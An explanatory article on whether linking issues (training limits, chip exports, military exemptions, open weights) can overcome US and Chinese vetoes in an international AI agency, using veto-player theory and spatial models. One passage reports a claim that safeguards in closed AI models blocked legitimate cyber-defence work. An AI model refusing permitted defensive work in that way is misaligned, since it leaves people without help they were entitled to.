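# Package deals in international AI negotiations: when linking issues makes unanimous agreement possible

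## Vetoes, the status quo and the idea of a package deal

In international negotiations on artificial intelligence (AI), governments disagree about safety limits on the most powerful systems, exemptions for military use, and access to compute, the advanced chips and data centres that companies use to train and run AI models. They also disagree about open weights, which are model parameters that a developer publishes so that anyone can run or modify the model. A package deal settles two or more such issues together, with each government conceding on one in return for a concession on another. Package deals matter for AI because several proposals for an international agency would let it act only when the United States and China both agree.

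### Why AI proposals contain vetoes

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most fully drafted example. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that wants governments to halt the development of AI far beyond human ability. Their treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP, the arithmetic steps a computer performs while training a model). An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would set policy and the budget by consensus, and a proposed change would fail without it. Either member could also veto decisions of the technical body that runs the treaty from day to day. Permitted training runs above 10²² FLOP would still need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors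 at the site.

The vetoes are meant to secure participation. Scher and colleagues think no agreement is viable without both the United States and China, and estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. They acknowledge that an agreement responds more slowly when more parties must consent to changing it, which is one reason their council starts with two members. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), a set of case studies of earlier security agreements, includes a looser version of this idea, in which the countries that lead in AI would have permanent seats or extra decision-making power.

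Replacing the veto with a voting rule may still leave major states able to block decisions. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider supermajority voting on rules that AI chips would enforce. They expect major states to fear that others would collude against them, and so to seek enough votes to block. A more drastic alternative is to limit other countries' say. Forethought, a research organisation, has proposed a US-led project to build advanced AI in which other countries influence only a small number of decisions. According to Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, this project would be less exposed to stalemate in the Security Council than a UN-led one, but China would be less likely to join, which could lead to racing or conflict.

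So the designer of an agency must decide whether to include a veto, which makes it easier for a rival power to join but harder for the agency to act afterwards.

### Basic terms

Suppose Government A and Government B each hold a veto in an agency whose rules ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. A wants a stricter limit, and B wants a looser one.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Veto player | An actor whose consent a change of policy requires | Government A, since the agency cannot alter the limit without it |
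| Status quo | The policy that stays in force if the parties reach no agreement | The limit of 10²⁴ |
| Policy space | The set of possible policies, with one axis for each issue | Every combination of a training limit and an amount of shared compute |
| Ideal point | The policy an actor likes best | A limit of 10²³ for A and of 10²⁵ for B |
| Salience | The weight an actor gives to one issue relative to the others | B would accept a much stricter limit for a little more compute, so compute has high salience for B |
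| Unanimity winset | The policies that every veto player prefers to the status quo | If the limit stood at 10²⁶, both governments would prefer 10²⁵ |
| Unanimity core | The policies that, once in force, unanimous consent cannot replace | Any limit from 10²³ to 10²⁵, because every move away from it hurts A or B |

In negotiation analysis, the zone of possible agreement is the set of deals that every party prefers to no deal. In the settings discussed here, it is the same as the unanimity winset.

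The status quo here means the outcome if talks fail, which can differ from the rule in force today. Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, the article that set out the theory of veto players, remarks that "default solution" would be the more accurate phrase. Under the treaty by Scher and colleagues, for example, the head of the technical body may tighten the training limit at once in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it. The stricter limit applies during those thirty days, but the old one is still the default, so a government that dislikes the change need only wait for it to lapse.

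### Deadlock on a single issue

With one issue, the winset is simple to calculate. Ganghof (2003) gives the standard method in *Promises and Pitfalls of Veto Player Analysis*. If an actor's ideal point is *x* and the status quo is *q*, the actor prefers every policy between *q* and 2*x* − *q*, the point equally far from the ideal on the other side. If the training limit is measured by its exponent, each tenfold change is one step and the status quo is 24. Government A, whose ideal is 23, prefers anything between 22 and 24, while Government B, whose ideal is 25, prefers anything between 24 and 26. The two ranges meet only at 24, the existing limit, so the winset is empty and each government vetoes whatever the other proposes.

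Smaller steps do not help, because even a slight tightening leaves B worse off. Splitting the difference does not help either, because the present limit already lies between the two ideal points. The deadlock would remain even if both sides negotiated skilfully and in good faith and better understood each other's wishes.

The same result also follows when a government's ideal point on an issue is the status quo. That government will veto every change, however modest, because the other side can offer it nothing better on that issue. This may be closer to the actual situation. In September 2026, The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* described a United States that sees no need for global controls and a China that does not oppose international oversight within a UN framework.

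A deadlock can still end if governments change their minds, and the number of vetoes hardly matters once their beliefs converge. Scher and colleagues count on such a change. They judge that neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt, but expect the political will to follow if leaders come to understand the risks. Something similar happened in tax policy. After the US tax reform of 1986, left-wing governments in other countries also cut tax rates for companies and high earners, and Ganghof's explanation is that finance ministers had changed their beliefs about what those rates would achieve.

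The status quo can also move while the treaty's text stays the same, so a deadlock can favour one side. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls threefold each year. At that pace, after two years a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would permit roughly what nine times as much computation permits today. If both governments care about the ability of the models rather than the number in the treaty, the limit in effect drifts towards B's ideal point and passes it early in the third year. From then on both would want to tighten it, but A would already have lost everything it hoped to protect, because B had no reason to hurry. The draft treaty restricts research into better algorithms partly to stop this drift.

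### Adding a second issue

Issue linkage can also resolve a deadlock, without a change of mind or a long wait. Governments negotiate two or more issues jointly, so that each can concede on one in return for a concession on another. Suppose the agency could also create a pool of shared compute. Government B wants the pool badly. Government A would rather not pay for it, but cares more about the training limit. The invented figures below show how much each government gains or loses relative to the status quo.

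| Proposal | Government A | Government B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter limit only | +6 | −2 | B vetoes |
| Compute pool only | −2 | +6 | A vetoes |
| Both together | +4 | +4 | Both accept |

Neither proposal can pass alone, but the two can pass together. B still dislikes the stricter limit and A still dislikes the pool, but the exchange works because the two governments place different weight on the two issues. Each must gain more on the issue it cares about than it loses on the other, and this condition can easily fail. If B's loss from the stricter limit were 7 instead of 2, the package would leave B at −1 and B would veto it. Adding a second issue therefore doesn't guarantee agreement, and an issue that both sides rank low is unlikely to give them enough to trade.

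Adding up the rows also assumes separable preferences, meaning that what a government wants on one issue does not depend on the outcome of another. This may not hold for AI. For example, if a large compute pool made secret training runs easier, A would lose more from the pool under a strict limit than under a loose one, and the true total for the package would be lower than +4.

Three other practices resemble package deals but work differently. With a *side payment*, the parties negotiate a single issue and one pays the other to agree. In the example, A gains 6 from the stricter limit and B loses 2, so A could win B's consent without a compute pool by offering any payment that both value at between 2 and 6. The difficulty is finding a payment that A can make and B will accept in exchange for a concession on national security.

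A *threat* uses one issue to extract a concession on another. Suppose A already sells chips to B and warns that it will stop unless B accepts the stricter limit. If B would be worse off by 5 without the chips and by 2 under the limit, it gives in and ends up 2 below where it began, whereas a package deal would leave it better off than before. Telling a threat from a package deal therefore depends on the baseline, which the parties will dispute in practice. Suppose a government restricts chip sales in January and offers in June to lift the restriction in return for a safety agreement. The government can describe this as an exchange, but the buyer will probably compare the offer with the sales it had before January and call it coercion.

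A *tie-in* is a procedural rule that no issue can be settled unless all the linked issues are. Two governments can trade concessions without such a rule, and it can also apply to issues that involve no trade. A tie-in may stop a party from securing what it wants and abandoning the rest, but it may also delay a point on which everyone already agrees.

### Tsebelis on vetoes and stable policy

Tsebelis developed his theory to compare national political systems, in which presidents, parliamentary chambers and coalition parties can all block legislation. His main claim in *Veto Players* (2002) is that the winset, the set of outcomes that can replace the status quo, is small when there are many veto players, when their positions are far apart and when each is internally united. A small winset makes large departures from the status quo impossible, a condition he calls policy stability.

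Adding a third veto player can shrink the winset or leave it unchanged but can never enlarge it, because the first two also prefer any policy that all three prefer to the status quo. For an AI agency, giving vetoes to the other permanent members of the UN Security Council, for example, could not make a given change easier, at least while the issues and everybody's preferences stay the same.

Greater distance between the parties' ideal points also shrinks the range of possible agreements. Suppose the limit is again 10²⁶ and both A and B want a stricter one. If their ideal points are 10²³ and 10²⁵, they can agree on anything between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶. If B's ideal point is instead halfway from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ on this scale, the range shrinks to between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. They can still agree, but A gets much less from it. Tsebelis adds that when changing policy itself takes considerable effort, the parties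 may not bother with so small an improvement.

The number of vetoes alone can mislead, however. A third government with an ideal point of 10²⁴, between those of A and B, would not block anything that A and B could agree on. Tsebelis calls this absorption. Who holds a veto may therefore matter more than how many do. Internal unity also matters, because a body that decides by majority among members with differing views may accept changes that an actor with a single view in the same position would refuse.

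Tsebelis does not call stability good or bad, because that depends on what one thinks of the status quo. For example, a veto rule that stops A from tightening a safety limit also stops B from loosening it.

Tsebelis found that countries with few veto players passed significant laws on working conditions more often than countries with many. Ganghof considers this effect small and not very robust. The most ideologically divided government passed on average about one labour law fewer than a single-party government, and the relationship is no longer statistically significant when four unusual governments, in Belgium, Sweden, Greece and the United Kingdom, are excluded. The measures of what parties wanted were also so crude that, if the test had failed, researchers would probably have blamed the measures and kept the theory. These criticisms don't refute the logic of the winset, but the evidence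 that it strongly affects real legislation is weaker, and it comes from national politics, where the players share a constitution and courts.

Ganghof also doubts the theory's assumption that actors accept every small improvement. An opposition party may reject a bill it mildly prefers because passing it would help the government at the next election. Rival powers could well do the same, refusing a deal that benefits them a little because it benefits the other side more. The range of deals they would accept would then be narrower than the winset.

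Another assumption has the opposite effect. Tsebelis gives every issue equal weight for every player and leaves out side payments and vote trades across issues. Ganghof recognizes that the theory needs these restrictions, because without them even a large number of veto players could easily agree if they cared about different things, and almost nothing general would follow. Package deals exploit these differences in priorities, which the theory sets aside.

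It remains to be shown that governments can use package deals to overcome vetoes. A treaty that covers several issues is not enough evidence, since its parties might have settled each issue separately. A failed package doesn't show that the approach can't work either, since it may have linked issues that offered the parties no useful trade. Studies need to establish whether, and under what conditions, packages produce agreements that separate talks on the same issues would not.

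## The public record: where governments stand on four AI issues

Whether a package deal could work for AI depends on the aims and priorities of the United States and China. Laws, plans and official statements are the main public evidence of what they want, but a government may exaggerate an objection to get more in return for dropping it. It may also take a different position in negotiations than it does in public. The European Union and developing countries would have no veto in a two-member agency, but their positions help to show whether the four issues are separate.

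### Safety limits

The safety axis runs from no restrictions on developing powerful AI, through compulsory testing, to a cap on training such as the one Scher and colleagues propose. As of late 2026, no international agreement imposes a cap, and domestic rules differ widely. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) contrasts the EU's binding tests for high-risk and general-purpose systems with US reliance on executive orders, voluntary disclosures and non-binding guidance. China requires companies to file their algorithms and undergo security assessments that the state can audit, according to *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026).

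President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Two days later, before a summit in Washington with China's leader, Xi Jinping, Trump posted that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Xi said the same day that AI development should always remain under human control. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) took Xi's remark as a sign of some openness to boundaries.

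However, Xi's phrase does not commit China to a limit on training. Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, reported that Beijing had dismissed the AI industry's own proposal for a slowdown as fearmongering. There are signs of Chinese interest in the underlying risks, though a government can take a risk seriously and still oppose a limit. MacCarthy (2026), in *Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track*, points to an advanced AI report, written by a group affiliated with China's internet regulator, that assesses threats in much the same terms as Western experts do.

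The US and China have come closest on sharing information. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security, the same week Trump publicly rejected controls. Trump and Xi then agreed to set up a safety channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Neither country has to slow its AI development to take part.

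Among developing countries, Pakistan has stated the conditions for its support most clearly. Its foreign minister told the UN Security Council that the top priority was to keep human judgment and control over AI. Pakistan also warned that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Other developing countries may not share its view, especially since Pakistan is a founding member of a Chinese-led AI organisation.

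The simplest argument for a package assumes a government like Government A in the previous section's invented example, which wanted a stricter training limit and would make concessions to get it. Neither the United States nor China publicly fits that description in late 2026. If both prefer to have no training limit, they have no reason to include one in a bargain, whatever else they exchange.

### Access to compute and benefits

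This heading covers two disputes. The United States and China disagree about how freely Chinese companies may buy or rent American chips. Countries with little computing capacity want a larger share, from any supplier that will provide it.

The United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment since 2022, but it has also allowed some sales for a fee. In August 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia and AMD, two American chip designers, could sell China their H20 and MI308 chips if they paid the US government 15 per cent of the revenue. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warned that such "pay-to-export" arrangements weaken American leverage. In December, according to a legal analysis on JD Supra, Trump offered to allow sales of the more powerful Nvidia H200 and AMD MI325X for a 25 per cent fee. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to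 License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January, replacing a presumption that officials would deny a licence with case-by-case review.

The January rule applies only to chips that score below 21,000 on total processing performance (TPP), the American measure of a chip's computing power. An independent laboratory in the United States must test them before export. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) notes that shipments to China from other countries still face a presumption of denial. Nvidia's H200s are made in Taiwan, so they pass through the United States first, where the government collects its 25 per cent as an import tariff. The United States obtained revenue for the chips but no commitment from China on AI safety, and it can hardly offer the same access again in a safety negotiation.

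In November 2026 the United States restricted rentals as well. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that provides more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies. That is about 570 chips at the January ceiling. Data centres already above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. The official aim, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), is to stop companies from using foreign data centres to get round existing controls.

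The most advanced chip that China can buy under licence is still the H200, one generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Congress may soon narrow the options further. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes a bill that would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips for at least 18 months, and *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026) reports that the chair of the Senate Banking Committee supports such measures. Each new restriction also gives the two sides another baseline to dispute. If Washington offered to lift the rental rule, for example, Beijing could treat that as merely restoring what it had in October.

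China has objected to the controls throughout. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported a protest in July, and Roytburg listed looser controls among Xi's main requests at the September summit. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that the dispute remained open after the two leaders met again in Shenzhen in November.

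Poorer countries have a more basic problem, which is access to computing power. Camelli and de Mooij cite UN figures showing that more than 150 countries have no AI computing hubs, while American and Chinese companies run over 90 per cent of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work. They propose regional hubs, shared compute and a voluntary fund. In July 2026 China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy, and presented it to the developing world as a way to share AI. The American approach is commercial. CSET quotes a White House official who wanted "the entire world" to run on American AI technology, and describes multibillion-dollar deals with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates as steps towards this. But the November rule also introduced licence requirements for advanced chips going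 to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Singapore, so these countries' access now depends partly on Washington's worries about China.

The EU wants more computing capacity of its own, but its €30 billion plan for very large AI data centres was still mostly unfunded in August, according to Stan (2026) in *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China*.

### Does China still want American chips?

Many proposed bargains assume that China would make concessions on safety to get American chips. MacCarthy doubts that China wants the chips. He argues that Chinese authorities see them as a vulnerability that Washington could exploit at any time. In his view, the authorities would rather support domestic suppliers, mainly Huawei, and train AI models on weaker chips for a while than depend on the United States permanently.

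China's conduct since January largely supports him. According to Stan, Washington cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, said that only a "very small quantity" had arrived (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). Some deliveries got through in August, but *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the companies had to keep most of their allowance outside mainland China. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). The same article cites an earlier report that Beijing might approve fewer than 200,000 in total, against the roughly 750,000 that Washington had cleared. Officials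 wanted companies to use the American chips for training and Chinese ones for inference (running finished models).

Later that month Nvidia said it had stopped shipping licensed chips to China and had no current plans to resume. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) notes that the company did not explain why, so the halt alone is not evidence of weak demand.

Chinese companies want the chips. In August Nvidia forecast no data-centre revenue from China, but it sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips there in the quarter ending 25 October. By the end of October an eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan in mainland China, about three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million units of a less powerful Nvidia product that American rules allow, at a total list price of over $35 billion. The "paucity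 of orders" for the H200 that Bessent described probably reflected Beijing's import policy more than weak demand.

The size of the stockpile is less well established than Beijing's restrictions on imports. The figure comes from two anonymous sources and is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales. If $2.4 billion had paid for 600,000 chips, each would have cost $4,000, but even a year earlier, a server's price worked out to more than $30,000 per chip. Nvidia may not have counted most of the stockpile as sales to China, or the figure may be too high.

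For a treaty, the Chinese government's preferences matter more than the companies' because the government would hold the veto. It has to weigh the extra computing power against greater dependence on American technology and fewer orders for Chinese chipmakers. Kessler, in a statement the Bureau of Industry and Security used to defend the January rule, said H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", and Beijing is trying to avoid depending on that ecosystem.

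One possible reason Xi still asks for looser controls is that they cover much more than the H200. Blackwell chips would give China more computing power, and chipmaking equipment would help it make its own chips. Beijing may also be playing down its interest in the H200 in the hope of getting a lower price.

An offer of H200s alone would therefore probably win few safety concessions from China. Newer chips or equipment might win more, but Washington is more reluctant to offer them. Beijing would also value chips already delivered more than a licence that Washington could later withdraw. Any chip offer should lose value as Chinese products improve, although Bessent thinks China is still many years behind.

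### Military exemptions

The military axis measures how much military AI is exempt from the rules that apply to other AI. The clearest legal example is Article 2 of the EU's AI Act, which excludes AI systems that governments or companies supply or use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It also excludes systems that are not on the EU market if their output is used in the EU only for those purposes.

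The word "exclusively" limits the exemption. If a company sells the same system for military and civilian purposes, the Act applies to it, although armed forces can still use that system for defence. A military system later adapted for policing or humanitarian work must also comply. The EU has the strictest civilian rules of the four, but it left military AI for others to regulate. The Act's preamble gives two reasons: the EU's treaties leave national security to the member states, and international law is a more suitable framework for rules on lethal force.

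The United States and China have begun to discuss that subject. After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. But his remarks in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) vary in scope. One version covers "any military decisions", while the other requires human involvement only in starting major military operations. The second would allow an AI system to choose targets or carry out smaller attacks by itself. Bessent's account is also one side's oral summary, which is weaker evidence than a text signed by both governments.

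Even the broader version would not settle the exemptions question. A rule that a person must approve an attack restricts how armed forces use AI, but it doesn't determine whether a defence ministry may train a model above the limit for civilian companies or whether foreign inspectors may enter its data centres. The United States and China could agree completely about human involvement and still both insist on exempting their military projects.

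Some developing countries have asked for more. In the 2023 Belén Communiqué, Latin American and Caribbean governments called for a legally binding treaty on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. This proposal too concerns the use of AI in weapons, so a government could support it without having a view on military training runs.

### Openness

The openness axis ranges from models that only their developer can run to models with open weights. As of late 2026, no international rule restricts publishing weights, so developers mostly decide for themselves.

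China has made openness part of its diplomacy. Its Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 supported cross-border open-source communities, and Roytburg describes Beijing as courting other countries with open-source AI. This appeals to governments and companies that do not want to depend on a few American suppliers. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, told the UN Security Council that safeguards in closed American models had blocked his team from using them against a cyberattack. The team defended itself with an open Chinese model instead.

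American policy on open models is divided. The government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged American companies to publish them. A rule from the last days of the Biden administration had put export controls on the weights of some advanced models, but it exempted published weights. The November 2026 chip rule abolished those controls. Tran notes that a federal agency has endorsed restricting access to certain weights if the government finds that the risks of wide availability outweigh the benefits.

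The current American debate is mostly about Chinese models. MacCarthy expected the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to revive proposals to ban Chinese open-weight models, partly because Nvidia had been a leading defender of open weights. Bessent has complained that cyberattackers are using "dangerous" Chinese models. The United States could ban the use of these models within its borders without China's agreement, but it would need that agreement to stop Chinese companies from publishing them, so publication is the more relevant subject for a package deal.

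The EU takes a middle position. Its AI Act exempts developers of free and open-source general-purpose models from some documentation duties, unless a model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. Among developing countries, Pakistan has warned about denial of technology, which Roytburg interprets as a criticism of either American chip controls or safety rules that would favour a few leading models over open ones. On either reading, Pakistan treats openness as a way to get access to technology.

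### How the issues affect one another

Negotiators could not settle these four issues independently even if the governments wished to. Published weights are the clearest case. Once people have downloaded a model, no later treaty can recall the copies. Users with the weights can retrain the model or remove its safeguards, a risk that Tran says companies cite when they keep weights private. A training limit agreed in 2028 would restrict new models but not those published in 2027, so a government that wants a strict safety limit later has a reason to seek restraint on publication now. But if a limit keeps new models relatively weak, publishing them is less dangerous, and a cautious government can accept more openness.

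Military exemptions can greatly weaken a safety limit. In the earlier example, Government A gained 6 from the training limit and lost 2 on the compute pool. If three-quarters of the training runs that the limit would stop are military and the treaty exempts them, the limit might be worth only 1.5 to A, which would then reject the package. The exemption could also cover more projects over time, because the same chips and models serve civilian and military purposes and a developer could reclassify a civilian project as military to escape the limit.

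The bargain people most often imagine, in which China accepts a safety limit in return for chips, is awkward because each part makes the other less valuable. Beijing has reportedly allowed H200 imports mainly for training, which a safety limit would restrict, so the stricter the limit, the less China would gain from the chips. Chips for inference would keep more of their value under a training limit, but China wants its own manufacturers to supply those. For the United States, the problem is that more chips in China would make a secret violation easier. An agreement could reduce this problem by keeping the chips in data centres that inspectors can visit, although Beijing might then find them less attractive.

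Open weights can partly replace access to compute. A country that cannot afford to train an advanced model can download one, though it still needs chips to run the model. Restricting open weights would therefore hurt developing countries more if they received no computing capacity in return.

### Are these really four dimensions?

Issues that affect one another can still divide governments in different ways. But if every government took the same relative position on all four issues, its view on one would predict its views on the others. The policy space would then effectively be a single line, and adding issues would only repeat the original disagreement. The table compares the directions of governments' public positions and lists the two compute disputes separately.

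| Issue | United States | China | European Union | Developing countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety limits | Rejects international controls, accepts incident reporting | Endorses human control, dismisses a slowdown | Binding tests at home | Pakistan wants human control without denial of technology |
| Chinese access to US chips | Restrict | Loosen US controls, but limit imports | No clear demand | Pakistan appears to criticise the controls |
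| Compute for poorer countries | Export American systems | Share AI through a new organisation | Build its own capacity | Seek wider access |
| Military AI | Human involvement, by Bessent's account | The same, by Bessent's account | Exempt from the AI Act | Latin America and the Caribbean want a treaty on autonomous weapons |
| Open weights | Encourages American models, debates banning Chinese ones | Promotes them | Lighter duties for lower-risk models | Pakistan appears sympathetic |

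Governments' positions on the four issues do not fit on a single scale from "for regulation" to "against regulation". The EU is the strictest on civilian safety but exempts military systems. The US and China are far apart on chip controls but much closer on human involvement in military decisions. Both want to supply developing countries, and they compete over whose technology those countries will use.

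A single dispute over which country will lead in AI may still explain much of what divides the two veto players. American officials restrict chips to preserve a lead, and China's open models weaken the commercial advantage of closed American ones. If each government judged every proposal only by its effect on this race, whatever helped one would hurt the other, and no combination of issues could benefit both. This explanation fits chips well and openness fairly well. It fits military AI less well, because both countries could suffer if an autonomous system started a conflict, and Bessent said the understanding on human involvement had "nothing to do with competition". It also fits serious accidents less well, because they too could harm both countries.

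The public record suggests that the four issues reflect fewer than four independent concerns for the United States and China, perhaps two. One is relative advantage, which covers most of the dispute about chips and open weights. The other is shared danger, which covers accidents and autonomous weapons. That would leave some room to trade concessions, but only if the governments also differ in their priorities.

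The two governments' priorities are harder to establish than their positions. China's clearest request is for looser chip controls. The United States has made no comparable request for a training limit, and its most specific complaint about Chinese AI concerns models that attackers use. On this evidence, a deal in which China promises to withhold its most dangerous models in return for better access to chips or equipment fits both governments' stated concerns more closely than one that exchanges chips for a training limit. Each government would also have to give up something it regards as an advantage in the AI race.

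## Spatial models: how a second issue can open a closed negotiation

The exact priorities of the United States and China are not public, but political scientists can still use spatial models to work out which patterns of preferences would allow a package deal. In these models, each possible policy is a point, and an actor's dissatisfaction with a policy is the distance between that point and the actor's ideal point.

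### Two deadlocks and one deal

The usual measure of dissatisfaction is a loss function. For each issue, it squares the distance between the policy and the actor's ideal point and multiplies the result by the salience of that issue. The actor's total loss is the sum over all the issues. With two issues:

loss = *s*₁(*x*₁ − *p*₁)² + *s*₂(*x*₂ − *p*₂)²

Here *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the policies on the two issues, *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the actor's ideal points, and *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the saliences. An actor accepts a proposal if its loss would be smaller than under the status quo. The function is old but still standard. *The Cherry-Picking Trap* (2026), for example, uses it to model a legislature that makes proposals to an executive with a veto.

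In an invented example, Governments A and B negotiate over verified safety limits and B's access to chips. The status quo is (0, 0). A higher first number means stricter limits, and a higher second number means more access. A's ideal point is (3, −1), so it wants much stricter limits and slightly less chip access for B. B's ideal point is (−1, 3), so it wants slightly looser limits and much more access. Both issues have a salience of 1 for both governments.

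| Proposal | A's loss | B's loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo (0, 0) | 10 | 10 | |
| Stricter limits only (1, 0) | 5 | 13 | B vetoes |
| More chip access only (0, 1) | 13 | 5 | A vetoes |
| Both together (1, 1) | 8 | 8 | Both accept |

Separate talks would fail on each issue because the status quo lies between the two ideal points on both axes. But the package reduces each side's loss from 10 to 8. For example, A's loss under the package is (1 − 3)² + (1 + 1)² = 8.

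The governments can trade even though each gives the two issues equal salience, because squaring the distance makes each further step away from the ideal point hurt more than the last. A starts three steps from its ideal on limits and one step from its ideal on chips, so it gains 5 from a step toward its ideal on limits and loses 3 from a step away from its ideal on chips.

If each government's loss were the sum of its distances on the two issues, this package would help neither side. A would be 3 + 1 = 4 steps from its ideal point at the status quo and 2 + 2 = 4 under the package. This matters because *Error in the Euclidean Preference Model* (2022) cites several works suggesting that adding distances this way may suit spatial models better, as well as an analysis that found the usual model inconsistent with real voting data. For the package to help both governments under this measure, they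 would need to differ in salience. If A counted limits double and B counted chips double, the package would lower both losses from 7 to 6.

### The lens of acceptable packages

When the two issues are equally salient, the policies that A prefers to the status quo fill a circle around A's ideal point whose edge passes through (0, 0). B has a circle of the same size. The winset is the area where the two circles overlap, a lens with one tip at (0, 0) and the other at (2, 2). It covers about 4 per cent of either circle's area.

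In separate talks, negotiators can move policy along only one axis at a time, and both axes lie outside the lens. They could try every possible safety limit, and then every possible level of chip access, without finding anything both would accept.

The shape of the lens also restricts the terms of the exchange. For small steps, B refuses unless each unit of stricter limits comes with more than a third of a unit of chip access, and A refuses unless it comes with less than three units. A package can also be too big. At (2, 2) both governments are back at a loss of 10, and at (3, 3) both are at 16, because each has conceded too much on the issue where it started close to its ideal.

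Some deals in the lens leave both governments worse off than they could be. At (0.5, 0.5), for example, each has a loss of 8.5, and both would do better at (1, 1). The efficient deals, from which neither government can gain without a loss to the other, lie on the straight line between the two ideal points. *Dominance in Spatial Voting with Imprecise Ideals* (Martin, Nganmeni and Tovey, 2019) gives the general result that the policies a group cannot unanimously improve on, called the unanimity core, fill the convex hull of its members' ideal points, the smallest shape without dents that contains them all. For three players, this is usually a triangle.

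Only a short stretch of the efficient line, from about (1.24, 0.76) to (0.76, 1.24), lies inside the lens. In *Veto Games*, Chen and Ordeshook (1998) studied players who take turns making proposals and can each veto any proposal. They found an equilibrium in which the first proposal is efficient and better for everyone than the status quo, so in this example it would fall on that stretch. Where it falls depends on bargaining power. If A could make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, it would choose a point just inside the (1.24, 0.76) end, which would cut A's loss to about 6.2 and leave B barely better off. Tsebelis points out that the power to make such offers matters more when the winset is large, because the proposer has more to choose from.

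The package works only if each government must accept or reject it as a whole. *The Item Veto's Sting* (Brown 2012) analyses the item veto, which lets an executive strike out part of a bill, as an institution that reduces the number of dimensions. If A could keep the stricter limits in the (1, 1) package and strike out the chips, its loss would fall to 5 and B's would rise to 13. B would foresee this and refuse to sign.

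### When one government wants more of everything

The governments may disagree in the same direction on every issue. Suppose that A's ideal point is (−1, −1) and B's is (1, 1), so that B wants stricter limits and more chip access, while A wants looser limits and less access. With equal salience, no package can help them both, because their circles touch only at the status quo. For any policy (*x*₁, *x*₂), the two losses add up to 4 + 2*x*₁² + 2*x*₂², which is smallest at the status quo. Any move that lowers one government's loss must therefore raise the other's by more.

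Now let the priorities differ. A gives limits a salience of 1 and chips a salience of 4, while B gives limits 4 and chips 1. The status quo costs each of them 5. Under the package (0.5, −0.5), which tightens limits and reduces chip access, the losses are:

- A: 1 × (1.5)² + 4 × (0.5)² = 3.25
- B: 4 × (0.5)² + 1 × (1.5)² = 3.25

Each government gets its way on the issue it cares about more. They still disagree on both issues, so the difference in salience alone makes agreement possible. Both could do slightly better at (0.6, −0.6), where each government's loss is 3.2. When saliences differ, the efficient deals lie on a curve instead of a straight line, and here the curve bends well away from the status quo.

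Only each government's own ranking of the issues matters. Multiplying both of A's saliences by ten would make all its losses look ten times as large without changing any decision, so negotiators do not need to establish which government cares more overall.

### The general condition

A single rule covers all these cases, using each player's marginal-gain vector, which lists how quickly the player's satisfaction rises with a small increase on each issue. With the squared loss function, the entry for an issue is 2 × salience × (ideal point − status quo). In the example where A wants stricter limits and B wants more chips, A's vector is (6, −2) and B's is (−2, 6).

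The rule applies when preferences are smooth, meaning satisfaction has no jumps or kinks, and concave, meaning each further step in a given direction adds no more satisfaction than the one before. A package that every player prefers to the status quo then exists if and only if no set of non-negative weights, with at least one positive, makes the weighted sum of the players' marginal-gain vectors zero.

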